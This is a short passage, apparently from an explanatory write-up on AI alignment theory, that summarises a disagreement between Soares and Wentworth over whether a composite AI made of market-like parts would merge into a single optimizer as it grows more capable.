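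Even if a composite AI starts out like such a market, it might not stay that way. Soares argues that intelligent members would make contracts that turn them into a single optimizer. Wentworth accepts this for highly intelligent members, but he doubts that a mind that began as a market of weak parts would choose to improve by making each part smarter. If it improved in some other way, its parts might never be able to make such contracts.
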